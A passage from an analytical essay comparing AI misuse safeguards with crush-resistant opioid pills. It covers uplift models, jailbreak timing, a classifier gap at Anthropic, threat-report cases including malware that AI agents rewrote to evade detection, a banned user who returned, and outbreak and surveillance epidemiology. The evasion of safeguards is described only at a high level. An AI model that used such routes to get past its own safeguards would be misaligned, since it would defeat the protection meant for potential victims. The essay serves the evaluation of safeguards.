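The uplift model, the part of the safety case that does the calculation, treats a safeguard as a cost in time. Some people will pay the cost and others will give up. For each version of the world, with or without the assistant,

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the world without an assistant contains the success curve for the unguarded one. Its definitions show that this is a slip.)

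The red team's result changes p(t). An attacker who needs r requests and makes Q of them a week will finish in r/Q weeks with an unguarded assistant. With a guarded assistant, the same attacker needs r/Q + E(r) weeks, where E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards. Attackers who keep going have the same chance of success but reach it later, and some will have stopped by then.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. 10% would keep trying for at least 10 weeks, 9% for at least 11 or 12, 3% for at least 30 and 2% for at least 40. Everyone who puts in the necessary time succeeds, and nobody else does. The task takes 40 weeks unaided. With an unguarded assistant it takes 100 requests, which at 10 a week is 10 weeks. Evading the safeguards adds 20 weeks.

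| Situation | Weeks needed | People who succeed | Successes added by this assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 20 | None |
| Unguarded assistant | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| Guarded assistant | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Guarded assistant, after someone shares a bypass | 11 | 90 | 70 |
| Guarded assistant, with a rival's unguarded product on sale | 12 | 90 | None |

The safeguards prevent 70 of the 80 added successes even though anyone with enough patience can defeat them. This result is the best argument for the approach, because every tested safeguard can be broken and the model's estimate includes the benefit of delay.

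A shared bypass removes most of that benefit. The attackers and the assistant's knowledge are unchanged, but evasion takes one week instead of twenty, so the safeguards prevent only 10 of the 80.

The rival's product also limits what this lab's safeguards can prevent. At least 90 people will succeed whether the lab releases a guarded assistant or none at all, so the safeguards prevent only the 10 further successes that an unguarded release would have caused. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that an attacker stopped by one model could "shop around" for another.

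After the subtraction, the guarded assistant also adds no successes here, which looks like a perfect score, but the result would be the same if its safeguard delayed attackers by two weeks instead of twenty. A lab could therefore report zero uplift because its own safeguards are good or because another developer's are bad.

### Which numbers are guesses

The calculation has seven inputs, and the red team measures one of them.

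| Input | Value in the invented example | Source in a real case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 1,000 | Expert judgment |
| Damage from each success | The same for all | Expert judgment |
| How long people persist | 10% for 10 weeks, down to 2% for 40 | Expert judgment |
| Time needed without the assistant | 40 weeks | Expert judgment |
| Time needed with it unguarded | 10 weeks | Expert judgment, using capability tests |
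| Requests made per week | 10 | Expert judgment, using capability tests |
| Time spent evading safeguards | 20 weeks | Red-team and ban tests, extended beyond the period tested |

Estimating risk from capability tests still takes a lot of guesswork. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, against 25% for plans written using only the internet, and every participant made critical errors. Nobody knows how many weeks that difference would save someone who tried to carry out the plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to tell from such results how much a model would help with a real project lasting months.

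Doubling the number of attempts in every row of the example, or the damage from each, doubles the risk but does not change the share of added successes that the safeguards prevent. A developer unsure about both guesses could therefore still defend a claim about that percentage, but could not show that the risk is below a threshold.

The percentage of successes prevented also depends on how many people persist, even when the red team's result is the same. If 60 of the 1,000 people, rather than 30, would keep going for 30 weeks, the guarded assistant adds 40 successes, and the safeguards prevent only half of the original 80. If only 20 people would keep going that long, the safeguards prevent all 80.

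Nobody has observed how long people persist in attempts of this kind. There are very few attempts, and a person who loses interest after a month leaves no record. The decoy websites measured a single click, and opioid users' forum posts concern a very different goal. Experts can propose a distribution, but they have almost no cases to check it against.

The model also assumes that the assistant doesn't affect persistence or the number of attempts. But someone who is making progress may continue for longer than they had planned, and an assistant could tempt people who would otherwise never have started. If the guarded assistant drew in another 200 people like the first 1,000, a 20% rise in attempts, 36 people would succeed. That is 16 more than with no assistant, instead of 10, so the uplift would be 60% larger.

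Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. They call the result a "toy model" but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right if the developer publishes its inputs, because critics can then replace a guess they dispute and check whether the conclusion still holds. They also reasonably worry that a developer that makes every guess as pessimistic as possible will keep raising false alarms.

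### Requests and testers

The quality of the measured input depends on the requests tested and the people testing them. An attacker may get dangerous information by asking questions that look harmless, so testers in the example may word requests however they like. But a set of requests can represent one well-understood route to harm much better than it can represent cybercrime, which has many routes. For such cases, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with those tasks, they probably can't get help with the rest.

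To keep testers motivated, the developer pays its contractors a wage plus a bonus for results, drops those who do much worse than the others, and hires nobody who owns shares in the company. These rules are sensible, but they are meant to meet a weak standard, that testers be more competent *on average* than novices. Because jailbreaks spread, testers should be measured against the best method a novice could copy.

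AISI's specialists needed seven hours to jailbreak a well-defended model. Adding seven hours to the 10 weeks in the invented example changes almost nothing, and nearly 100 people still succeed. A novice who needed ten times as long would spend 70 hours, or less than two working weeks, and 90 people would succeed. Safeguards can add 20 weeks only if the attacker has to keep working to get past them, either because the developer fixes each jailbreak and bans each account or because every request needs new work. The example therefore includes a developer that updates its models against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours.

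### Testing that continues after release

The safety case uses three policies to cover the months after release. The developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below the threshold. The developer keeps testing while the assistant is in use, and the red team can spend months searching for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as an attacker might. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

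Clymer and colleagues tested whether responding within a month is fast enough. They simulated misuse attempts that start at random times, then assumed that a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, which leaves about two months to notice the jailbreak if responding takes one.

The invented attack shows why there is a delay. With the shared bypass the task takes 11 weeks, so nobody who starts on the day the bypass appears can finish within a month. Someone already 20 weeks into the 30-week version could, because the last third would take under four weeks with the bypass. A month is far too long for an attack that needs only a few days of help, and Clymer and colleagues leave such attacks as an open problem.

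A deadline is still an improvement on the FDA's guidance, which sets none for revising a label. But the month is arbitrary, and the policy depends on a company being willing to restrict a product that earns it money, based on a model that relies on many guesses.

### Safety cases in words

Google DeepMind has outlined two kinds of misuse safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that its model is not capable enough to make serious harm much more likely, and supports this with tests on proxies for dangerous tasks. Once a model is that capable, the developer needs a control case, in which it argues that refusals, monitoring and restricted access keep attackers from using those capabilities, and uses red-teaming to check whether these measures are sufficient. Clymer and colleagues also built a control case, but they calculate an estimate of the risk. Google DeepMind leaves it to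 judgment whether the measures are sufficient, which avoids false precision but gives outsiders no figure to dispute.

No lab appears to have published a case with the full calculation. The closest is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which defends the safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025 against AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic rejected a numerical target because it had no solid real-world statistics to base one on. Instead, it set itself the qualitative standard of identifying the most likely ways AI could help individuals with such weapons and putting "significant obstacles" in their way.

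Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks that keep the model's answers accurate. The four people who answered all eight questions in its public challenge took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. That is little more than a working week, so the argument depends on jailbreaks being hard to obtain and quickly fixed. Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would exist on no more than one day in every five to ten. It also warned that the classifiers on its real service might be weaker than those in the challenge, because they were smaller and could not block as many harmless requests.

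As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025, which was better than it had predicted. But the investigators it hired might have missed any traded in private, and the universal jailbreaks its own testers found "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It judged its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible".

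Anthropic applied that rating both to the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose and to the risk if every company had models and practices like its own. The invented example shows why readers need both ratings. With an unguarded rival on sale, the guarded assistant adds no successes. If every company guarded its assistant equally well, the estimate would be 10 successes. In 2025 Anthropic had used a different baseline, the tools that attackers had in 2023. That baseline prevents a lab from excusing its own model by pointing to newer ones elsewhere.

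### When the safeguards were switched off

Clymer and colleagues support the claim that safeguards will stay in place with the developer's own commitments and the observation that no outsider seems likely to remove them. A failure at Anthropic suggests this claim needs much better evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic disclosed the failure in a risk report in August 2026.

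In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic listed the users it exempted from the classifiers: up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company, users with US security clearances on government networks, and a few hundred others. The contractors were not on the list, and many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out a dangerous person.

The gap probably did no harm. Anthropic had a model search the conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with a sample of the red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But every red-team result from those eleven months described a system that these 50,000 people were not using, and they needed no time to evade the classifiers. Anthropic has since raised its February rating from "very low" to "low", which partly undoes its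 published safety case, and says that other gaps it doesn't know about are now more likely.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the disclosure and agrees that undiscovered gaps are the main worry. Mowshowitz would think it quite likely that someone who claimed to have got past the classifiers had avoided them altogether, without needing a jailbreak.

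Mowshowitz also doubts that an attacker needs sustained help. A person might be stuck on only one or two steps, and a single conversation could solve them. If so, the uplift model's assumption that time is saved steadily with each request would be wrong, and a jailbreak that worked for one afternoon could matter as much as one that lasted a month. Anthropic had considered this in February and argued that someone with months to spend would gain far more from repeated advice, and that its classifiers are also meant to block brief requests. But it acknowledged that it would be less confident if short conversations turn out to help a lot. Neither side has much evidence, and an uplift trial that limited some volunteers to one conversation could provide some.

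Mowshowitz also argues that AISI seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and that there is no reason to think AISI is the best anyone could be. This criticism applies directly to the claim that a developer's red team is at least as good as the attackers.

The August report gave numerical estimates for one threat, the development of new kinds of weapon by well-resourced groups. As Mowshowitz recounts them, Anthropic gave each group a 1% to 10% chance of trying, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding, and a successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500, a 400-fold range even before accounting for the number of groups. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low. He could dispute them because Anthropic published them, but the range is too wide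 to show whether a safeguard that halved the risk had brought it below a threshold. For chemical and biological threats as a whole, the argument is still mostly in words. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic formalised these threats less than the risk of a model acting against its developers' wishes.

Outside reviewers can test such an argument even when the public cannot see all the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the February report's section on automated research and had access to unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. The review did not cover misuse. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can order an outside review of the company's risk reports,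 but The Next Web reported that the trust had not done so for the August report.

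## Case reports and outbreak investigations

A risk model covers only the failures its builders thought of. Case reports start with a harm somebody has noticed, and investigators trace it back to its cause. Doctors and health departments discovered two serious harms of a crush-resistant opioid pill this way, after it went on sale.

Endo released a new version of Opana ER, its oxymorphone tablet, in February 2012. The next year, the FDA refused to let the company claim that the new version deterred abuse.

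### Fifteen patients in Tennessee

In August 2012 a kidney specialist told the Tennessee Department of Health about three patients who seemed to have thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a disorder in which clots form in small blood vessels and red blood cells break apart. About one person in 100,000 develops it each year. All three patients lived in the same rural county and injected drugs.

The department asked specialists, dialysis centres and the regional poison centre whether they had seen other cases. Marder, Kirschke and colleagues (2013) report in *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse* that by the end of October the department knew of 15 patients, none of whom had died. The earliest diagnosis was in April, two months after the new tablet went on sale. Fourteen of the 15 patients said they had injected it.

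Fourteen of the 15 patients had injected the new Opana ER, but that alone doesn't show that the drug caused their illness. If nearly everyone in the area who injected drugs was using it, a similar proportion would be expected whatever the cause. Twelve of the patients also had signs of hepatitis C and seven had sepsis, and infections can cause similar blood problems.

The department found a comparison group of 28 people at a methadone clinic in eastern Tennessee who had injected drugs in the previous six months and did not have the disorder.

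| | Had injected the new tablet | Had not | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the blood disorder | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Comparison group | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |

Dividing 14 by 0.4 gives an odds ratio of 35.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 312.1. The interval is so wide because the result depends heavily on one patient. If a second patient had denied injecting the tablet, the ratio would have been about 16. The one patient who did not mention Opana ER to the department had mentioned it to health-care providers, but the investigators still counted that patient as a "no" because they had only interviews for the comparison group and wanted to treat both groups alike.

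Infection does not explain the result, because seven of the eight patients without sepsis had also injected the tablet, which gives an odds ratio of 17.5 (1.8 to 166.0). The comparison group came from a methadone clinic, where people may inject less often than people who are not in treatment. It also had a smaller share of women, who are more prone to the disorder, than the patient group. These differences may have inflated the ratio, but they would have to be very large to account for all of it.

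FDA scientists then injected guinea pigs with the tablet's inactive ingredients, without the opioid, and reported the results in slides that accompany Fields (2017), *Regulatory History of Opana ER*. The injections damaged the animals' red blood cells and kidneys, and higher doses did more damage. The scientists mainly blamed polyethylene oxide, which Endo had added to make the tablet hard to crush, so the safeguard itself was probably making people ill. It is still unclear why the disorder was so much rarer among people who injected the new OxyContin, which contains the same ingredient.

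A report of one or two patients can also be informative. *Thrombotic Microangiopathy Secondary to Intravenous Abuse of Opana® ER* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes two roommates. Doctors could not explain one roommate's illness until the other arrived at the hospital with similar symptoms and both admitted injecting Opana ER. The second woman recovered, went back to injecting the drug and developed the disorder again within months. Such a relapse is good evidence about the cause in one person, though she also had a joint infection the second time.

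### HIV in Scott County

In January 2015, Indiana health officials began investigating 11 HIV infections in a rural county that had usually seen fewer than five a year. *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) counted 135 diagnoses by April 21 in a community of 4,200 people. Of those diagnosed, 108 said they injected drugs, and all 108 named oxymorphone as their drug of choice. *Harm reduction in the USA* puts the county's total for 2015 at 181, while *Drugs of Abuse and Their Impact on Viral Pathogenesis* gives a figure of over 200.

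Investigators disagreed about which tablets people had injected. Conrad and colleagues wrote that most were not designed to resist crushing. If so, the new crush-resistant design could hardly have caused the outbreak, and generic copies of the old tablet were still on sale. But Brooks (2017), in *CDC Outbreak Investigations Involving OPANA® ER*, told the FDA's advisers that people had injected the new tablet. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, based this on interviews and focus groups with 56 local people who injected drugs. Most could describe the new tablet without prompting, and the interviewers had photographs for those who could not. In a separate survey at the county's syringe programme, 131 of 148 people said they were injecting Opana ER.

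The later account is more convincing because its interviewers set out to identify the tablet, whereas Conrad and colleagues were writing during an emergency.

### From snorting to injecting

Several people the CDC interviewed had snorted Opana ER until the new tablet made that too difficult, and then started to inject. "I'd rather snort than shoot," one of them said. According to Brooks, the tablet also raised the risk of infection because its gelling ingredient led people to divide a dose into several injections, and its high price on the street led them to share pills and equipment.

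Calls to US poison centres show the same shift in route nationwide. The table gives yearly averages because the two periods in the FDA's figures differ in length.

| Calls a year about abuse of Opana ER | Old tablet, 2010 to 2011 | New tablet, mid-2013 to mid-2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Snorting or inhaling | 49 | 13 |
| Injecting | 10 | 18 |
| All routes, including unknown | 145 | 63 |

Sales of Opana ER also fell after 2011, which explains some of the drop in snorting but makes the rise in injecting more striking. Calls about slow-release oxycodone showed no similar shift after Purdue reformulated OxyContin. FDA staff called the evidence that the new Opana ER caused the shift "compelling".

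Endo had tested the tablet on people who snort opioids. The 38 volunteers in the analysis gave the crushed tablet an average peak liking score of 70, compared with 88 for pure oxymorphone powder. By the FDA's formula, that is a 46% reduction, twice what the new OxyContin achieved against oxycodone powder. FDA staff concluded from the trial that snorting would decrease, and it later did.

The trial could not reveal the move to injection because volunteers snorted every dose. A volunteer who dislikes snorting the tablet gives it the same low score whether they would next give up, swallow it or inject it. Other evidence did point to injection. Laboratory tests showed that users could still prepare the tablet for a syringe, and the body absorbs only about 10% of swallowed oxymorphone, so swallowing was a poor substitute for snorting. In 2017, after the shift had already happened, FDA staff put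 these findings together and wrote that they "might predict a shift to the intravenous route".

It is less certain whether the new tablet increased the total amount of injecting. Injection of Opana ER was rising before the tablet changed, and in one of Endo's studies people injected the unprotected generics at similar rates. Reuters' *Risk of Endo's opioid painkiller outweigh benefits* (2017) reported that FDA staff could not say whether the new tablet was directly responsible for the rise. So the tablet very probably changed how people abused Opana ER, but people might have injected just as much without it.

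The same Endo study shows why outbreak investigations are useful even when a company collects data on a large scale. It drew on more than 370,000 assessments of people with possible drug problems, at hundreds of sites. None of the sites was in Indiana, so its analysts could not have seen what was happening in Scott County.

### Other causes of the outbreak

A crush-resistant tablet cannot start an HIV outbreak by itself, because someone has to bring the virus into a group of people who share syringes. Syringe exchange was illegal in Indiana at the time. Conrad and colleagues describe a county where 19% of people lived in poverty, the immediate community had a single health-care provider, and as many as three generations of a family injected together. *Identification and characterization of tweets related to the 2015 Indiana HIV outbreak* reports that hospital admissions in Indiana rose by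 413% for heroin abuse and by 155% for prescription drug abuse between 2005 and 2014.

Oxymorphone was also risky regardless of how the tablet was made. Its effect wears off within hours, so people inject it many times a day. In a hepatitis C outbreak in New York State in 2011, before the new tablet existed, 26 of 34 infected people had injected prescription opioids, compared with 27 of 66 uninfected people. Opana was the opioid they named most often.

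The Scott County interviews establish that the tablet's design could lead to infection, because people described how this happened to them. The interviews cannot show how many of the 181 infections would have happened without that design.

### The tablet's removal

In March 2017 the FDA's outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the new Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks. Some wanted the drug withdrawn, while others preferred tight restrictions on prescribing, according to Citeline's *Opana ER Looking At REMS*. Citeline's *US FDA Strategy On Abuse-Deterrent Opioids Needs Rethinking, Panelists Say* reports that some also told the agency to prioritize deterring injection over deterring other routes. That is sensible, since injecting is more dangerous than snorting.

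On June 8 the agency asked Endo to withdraw Opana ER. FDA (2017) describes this as its first step to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse. Endo replied that the request did not indicate doubt about the drug's "safety or efficacy when taken as prescribed" (Brennan, 2017, *FDA Calls to Remove Endo Opioid From US Market*). The Hospitalist reports that Endo later agreed to withdraw the drug but repeated that defence.

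Endo's reply may well be true, but it concerns patients who swallow the tablet, and the FDA was also considering harm to people who inject it. The agency did not need to know how many infections the design had caused, because a regulator can reasonably remove a product on weaker evidence than it would need to accept that the product works. Removing only the new tablet is harder to justify, given how often people in Endo's study injected the generics.

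### Cases that AI developers publish

AI developers publish their own case reports, which they call threat reports. Anthropic finds cases through its detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Anthropic cautions that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Medical journals select case reports by much the same criteria.

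OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to plan a covert propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister for a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The safeguard worked as OpenAI intended but apparently did not prevent the harm, and OpenAI would probably not have known this if the user had not come back for help with the reports.

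In another case, a network that was probably in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. OpenAI banned the accounts, but by then the network may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. Those figures come from what the scammers typed, and OpenAI could not verify them. The model's refusals clearly did not stop the scam, but the unverified figures are not enough to tell how much money a quicker ban would have saved.

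Hackers had stolen the API key from a company that supplied software to one of their victims. The attacker who then used it for three weeks broke into a French retail chain, among other targets.

Anthropic also banned a Russian-speaking espionage group that had used Claude at every stage of its operations. When a security product detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents automatically rewrote the program until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, and the group had taken email records from at least eight of them. The ban may have prevented further thefts, but the safeguards that should have acted earlier had not prevented these thefts.

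### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Other cases become public through police, courts or journalists. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and human reviewers examined it. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI then closed the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. Mother Jones (2026) reports that some staff had debated whether to tell the police. According to one of the lawsuits that followed, OpenAI's system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

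Detection, review and the ban had all worked, but the attacker also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed this account, which the company discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

In September 2026 the journalist Mark Follman published an article about the attacker's conversations on both accounts. He found that ChatGPT had sometimes refused but that the attacker had got around the refusals. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) pointed out that the article did not describe its sources. Follman then said in an interview that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including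 whether its systems ever flagged the second account. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI needs better review if its systems flagged the account and nobody acted, or better detection if they never flagged it.

Nobody can tell from this case whether ChatGPT made the attack more likely, or whether alerting the police would have prevented it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting them (DW), and the company says it would refer the June 2025 account under its present rules. One terrible case is a good reason to reconsider a referral rule, but it can't be used to estimate how many harmless people the new rule will lead OpenAI to report to the police.

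Many public cases lack even this much detail about the safeguards. Futurism lists questions that the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University asked ChatGPT. Such questions show what a suspect wanted to know, but investigators also need the model's answers and the company's internal alerts to learn anything about a safeguard.

### Failures without a rate

A single case can disprove a claim that a safeguard always works, and it can show a developer what to fix. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a banned user returned unnoticed, and in the stolen key case, an attacker posed as a trusted customer. A red team might have predicted both failures, but these cases show that they happened in practice.

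Case reports cannot show how often a safeguard fails. Suppose a developer learns of ten banned users who came back and caused harm. The safeguard failed half the time if 20 banned users tried to return, but only 0.1% of the time if 10,000 tried. The cases alone don't show how many tried, so they can neither support nor refute Anthropic's statement in August 2025 that its safeguards were "generally effective".

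Counting reports over time does not solve the problem. The FDA's database of side effects held 31 reports of people snorting or injecting Opana ER before the new tablet and 77 afterwards. Official warnings in 2012 asked doctors to look out for such patients, which may explain some of the increase. The FDA warns that the database contains duplicates, misses many cases and cannot be used to calculate a rate. The number of threat reports can rise for similar reasons, such as a company hiring more investigators.

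How a case comes to light also affects what it can show. A developer's own reports contain only misuse that the developer found, so they leave out its worst detection failures. Police and journalists start from a harm, which is how the second Tumbler Ridge account emerged, but they mostly investigate dramatic violence. Scam victims seldom learn which model wrote the messages. A person who gives up after a refusal produces no case, so case reports largely miss the safeguards' successes.

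### A comparison group for AI

Tennessee's investigators learned a lot from only 43 people. Comparing cases with similar people who were not cases works well for rare events, because investigators don't have to follow thousands of people and wait for a few to fall ill. Serious misuse of AI is also rare, so the method should suit it.

AI developers already have cases of misuse to study. Anthropic, for example, has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Like the 15 patients before the visit to the methadone clinic, these accounts lack a comparison group. If most of them used a particular programming tool, that might be a warning sign, or most programmers might use it.

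A developer might want to know whether people who return after a ban are especially good at getting past its safeguards. The cases would be accounts that obtained harmful help, and the comparison group would be accounts that asked for similar help without success. Suppose returning users hold 18 of 30 successful accounts and 12 of 60 unsuccessful ones. The odds are 18 to 12 in the first group and 12 to 48 in the second, so the odds ratio is 6. The developer would then have good reason to focus on recognising returning users.

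The result would be worthless if the developer found its cases by watching returning users more closely than others. Investigators in Tennessee avoided this mistake by defining the illness by blood test results rather than drug use. A developer could avoid it by having reviewers grade a random sample of suspicious conversations without knowing who the users were. It should also use the same method to look for earlier bans in both groups.

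Such a study can be small. If 20% of the comparison group were returning users, about 170 accounts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. The randomised trial of a warning described earlier would need about 6,000 in each group.

Studying actual harm would be harder. The cases might be people who completed a fraud, and the comparison group might be people whom the police caught before any victim paid. Investigators would need chat records from every model each person had used, and no single company holds them all. A court or regulator could demand them, though it would have to weigh the privacy of suspects who turn out to be innocent.

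## Routine monitoring of products in use

Investigators can't work out how often a safeguard fails from case reports alone, because the reports lack a denominator. Routine monitoring can supply one. Researchers count every event of one kind that reaches a particular source, such as a poison centre, and divide by the number of residents, prescriptions or patients. They repeat the count every month and look for a change.

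The FDA chose this method to find out whether the new OxyContin had reduced abuse, and the drug suited a before-and-after study unusually well. Purdue stopped shipping the old tablet in August 2010 and began shipping the new one a few days later. By December, the new tablet accounted for 91% of the brand's prescriptions. But at the same time, police were closing "pill mills" (clinics that sold prescriptions to almost anyone) and new treatment centres were opening. US opioid prescriptions peaked in 2012 and had fallen by 41% by 2019, according to The Hospitalist (2020).

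### Abuse per resident and abuse per prescription

When prescribing falls overall, the choice of denominator matters a great deal. If prescriptions for a drug and reports of its abuse both fall by 30% in an area with a million residents, reports per resident fall by 30% but reports per prescription stay the same.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 10,000 | 7,000 | −30% |
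| Reports of abuse | 100 | 70 | −30% |
| Reports per 100,000 residents | 10 | 7 | −30% |
| Reports per 1,000 prescriptions | 10 | 10 | None |

The manufacturer could correctly announce that abuse had fallen by 30%, and a critic could correctly reply that each prescription was as likely to lead to abuse as before.

The better measure of the tablet's design depends on why prescriptions fell. If doctors were prescribing less of every opioid, the design didn't cause the fall, and the rate per prescription correctly shows no effect. But some people may have been faking pain to get tablets they could snort, and stopped asking when the new ones were hard to crush. In that case the design caused part of the fall, and dividing by prescriptions hides that effect. Both probably happened with OxyContin, so it makes sense to report both rates.

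A new drug can make the two rates diverge even further. Severtson, Kreider and colleagues (2020), in *Postmarketing Analysis of Misuse, Abuse, and Diversion of Xtampza ER*, followed an abuse-deterrent oxycodone whose prescriptions rose 50-fold while cases of abuse stayed rare and did not increase. If the number of cases stays level during such a rise, the rate per resident also stays level, but the rate per prescription falls by 98%.

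Severtson and colleagues also compared Xtampza ER with other drugs. Per prescription, poison centres received 2.5 times as many reports about unprotected slow-release opioids as about Xtampza ER, and 5.2 times as many about other abuse-deterrent slow-release opioids. The other abuse-deterrent pills were probably reported twice as often as unprotected ones because they include OxyContin, which is well known among drug users, and because doctors may choose protected pills for the patients they worry about, rather than because their protection attracts abuse. Since drugs can differ in these ways, it is safer to compare a drug with its own past than with a different drug.

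### Two studies in treatment centres

The strongest evidence for the new tablet came from 66,897 assessments of people with possible drug problems. *Evaluating the effectiveness of reformulated extended-release oxycodone with abuse-deterrent properties* (2023), which Purdue funded, describes the study in full. People reported on a computer which drugs they had abused in the past 30 days and how they had taken them, with photographs to help them identify each pill. The researchers compared the two years before July 2010 with the four years from January 2011. They used only the 34 sites, in ten states, that had sent data every quarter, so that a change in the mix of sites would not be mistaken for a change in abuse.

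The share of people who reported snorting or injecting OxyContin was 31% lower after the change (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%). Relative to the number of tablets dispensed nearby, it fell 29%. The Hospitalist reported a drop of "up to 52%", but that is the researchers' estimate of the sudden fall between the last quarter before the change and the first quarter after it, and the four-year average is the fairer summary.

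The study's comparators were slow-release morphine, ordinary hydrocodone pills and a mixed group of other strong opioids. The raw numbers of reports of snorting or injecting show that the result depends heavily on which comparator is used.

| Drug | Reports before | Reports after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxyContin | 989 | 2,866 | 2.9-fold |
| Other strong opioids | 1,924 | 6,101 | 3.2-fold |
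| Hydrocodone pills | 820 | 4,009 | 4.9-fold |
| Slow-release morphine | 90 | 641 | 7.1-fold |

Reports of every drug increased because the later period was twice as long and included many more assessments. But the same people answered questions about all the drugs, so the increases are comparable. If OxyContin reports had grown as fast as hydrocodone reports, there would have been about 4,800, and the actual number is 41% lower. Measured against the other strong opioids, the shortfall is only 9%. This crude calculation leaves out the adjustments in the study's statistical models, and the other strong opioids are an awkward group to compare against. They include slow-release oxymorphone, which Endo made harder to snort in 2012, and this would make OxyContin's improvement look smaller. They also include ordinary oxycodone, which some OxyContin users may have switched to, and this would make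 the improvement look bigger.

Using the number of assessments as the denominator is also a problem, because that number depends on who is sent for assessment. Programmes for drunk or drugged drivers accounted for about 21% of all assessments, but only 1% to 2% of those in which people reported snorting or injecting an opioid. If courts had started sending more drunk drivers, the share of people reporting OxyContin would have fallen with no change in drug use. The comparators protect against this error, because more drunk drivers would lower every drug's share alike. *Data and Methods for Evaluating the Impact of Opioid Formulations* (2017), an FDA discussion paper, raises concerns about such changes in court referrals and treatment funding.

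According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, the FDA called the evidence that snorting and injecting OxyContin had fallen "fairly compelling", though mainly for people with advanced drug problems. It did not find the same study compelling on overall OxyContin abuse. Bloomberg's *Abuse-Deterrent OxyContin’s Benefit Unclear Years After Approval* attributes the unclear overall benefit to a slight rise in abuse by mouth.

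A separate study used questionnaires from 63,528 people entering methadone clinics and other treatment programmes. It found that OxyContin abuse fell by up to 27% relative to unprotected opioids such as oxycodone, hydrocodone and morphine, which were also the comparators in the poison-centre study. The questionnaire asked which drugs people had used to get high in the past month, but the study had no information on how they took them, so it could not test whether the design had reduced snorting and injecting, as intended. The FDA called the findings mixed.

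Studies like these also depend on people naming the right pill. *Comment* (Radin, 2019), a talk by an FDA epidemiologist, mentions that the network behind the questionnaires had found evidence of misreported product names. These errors distort results most when few people use a product. Suppose 20 of 10,000 respondents have abused a rare pill and another 50 tick its name by mistake. If actual abuse then halves and the number of mistakes stays the same, reports fall from 70 to 60, a drop of only 14%.

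### Calls to poison centres

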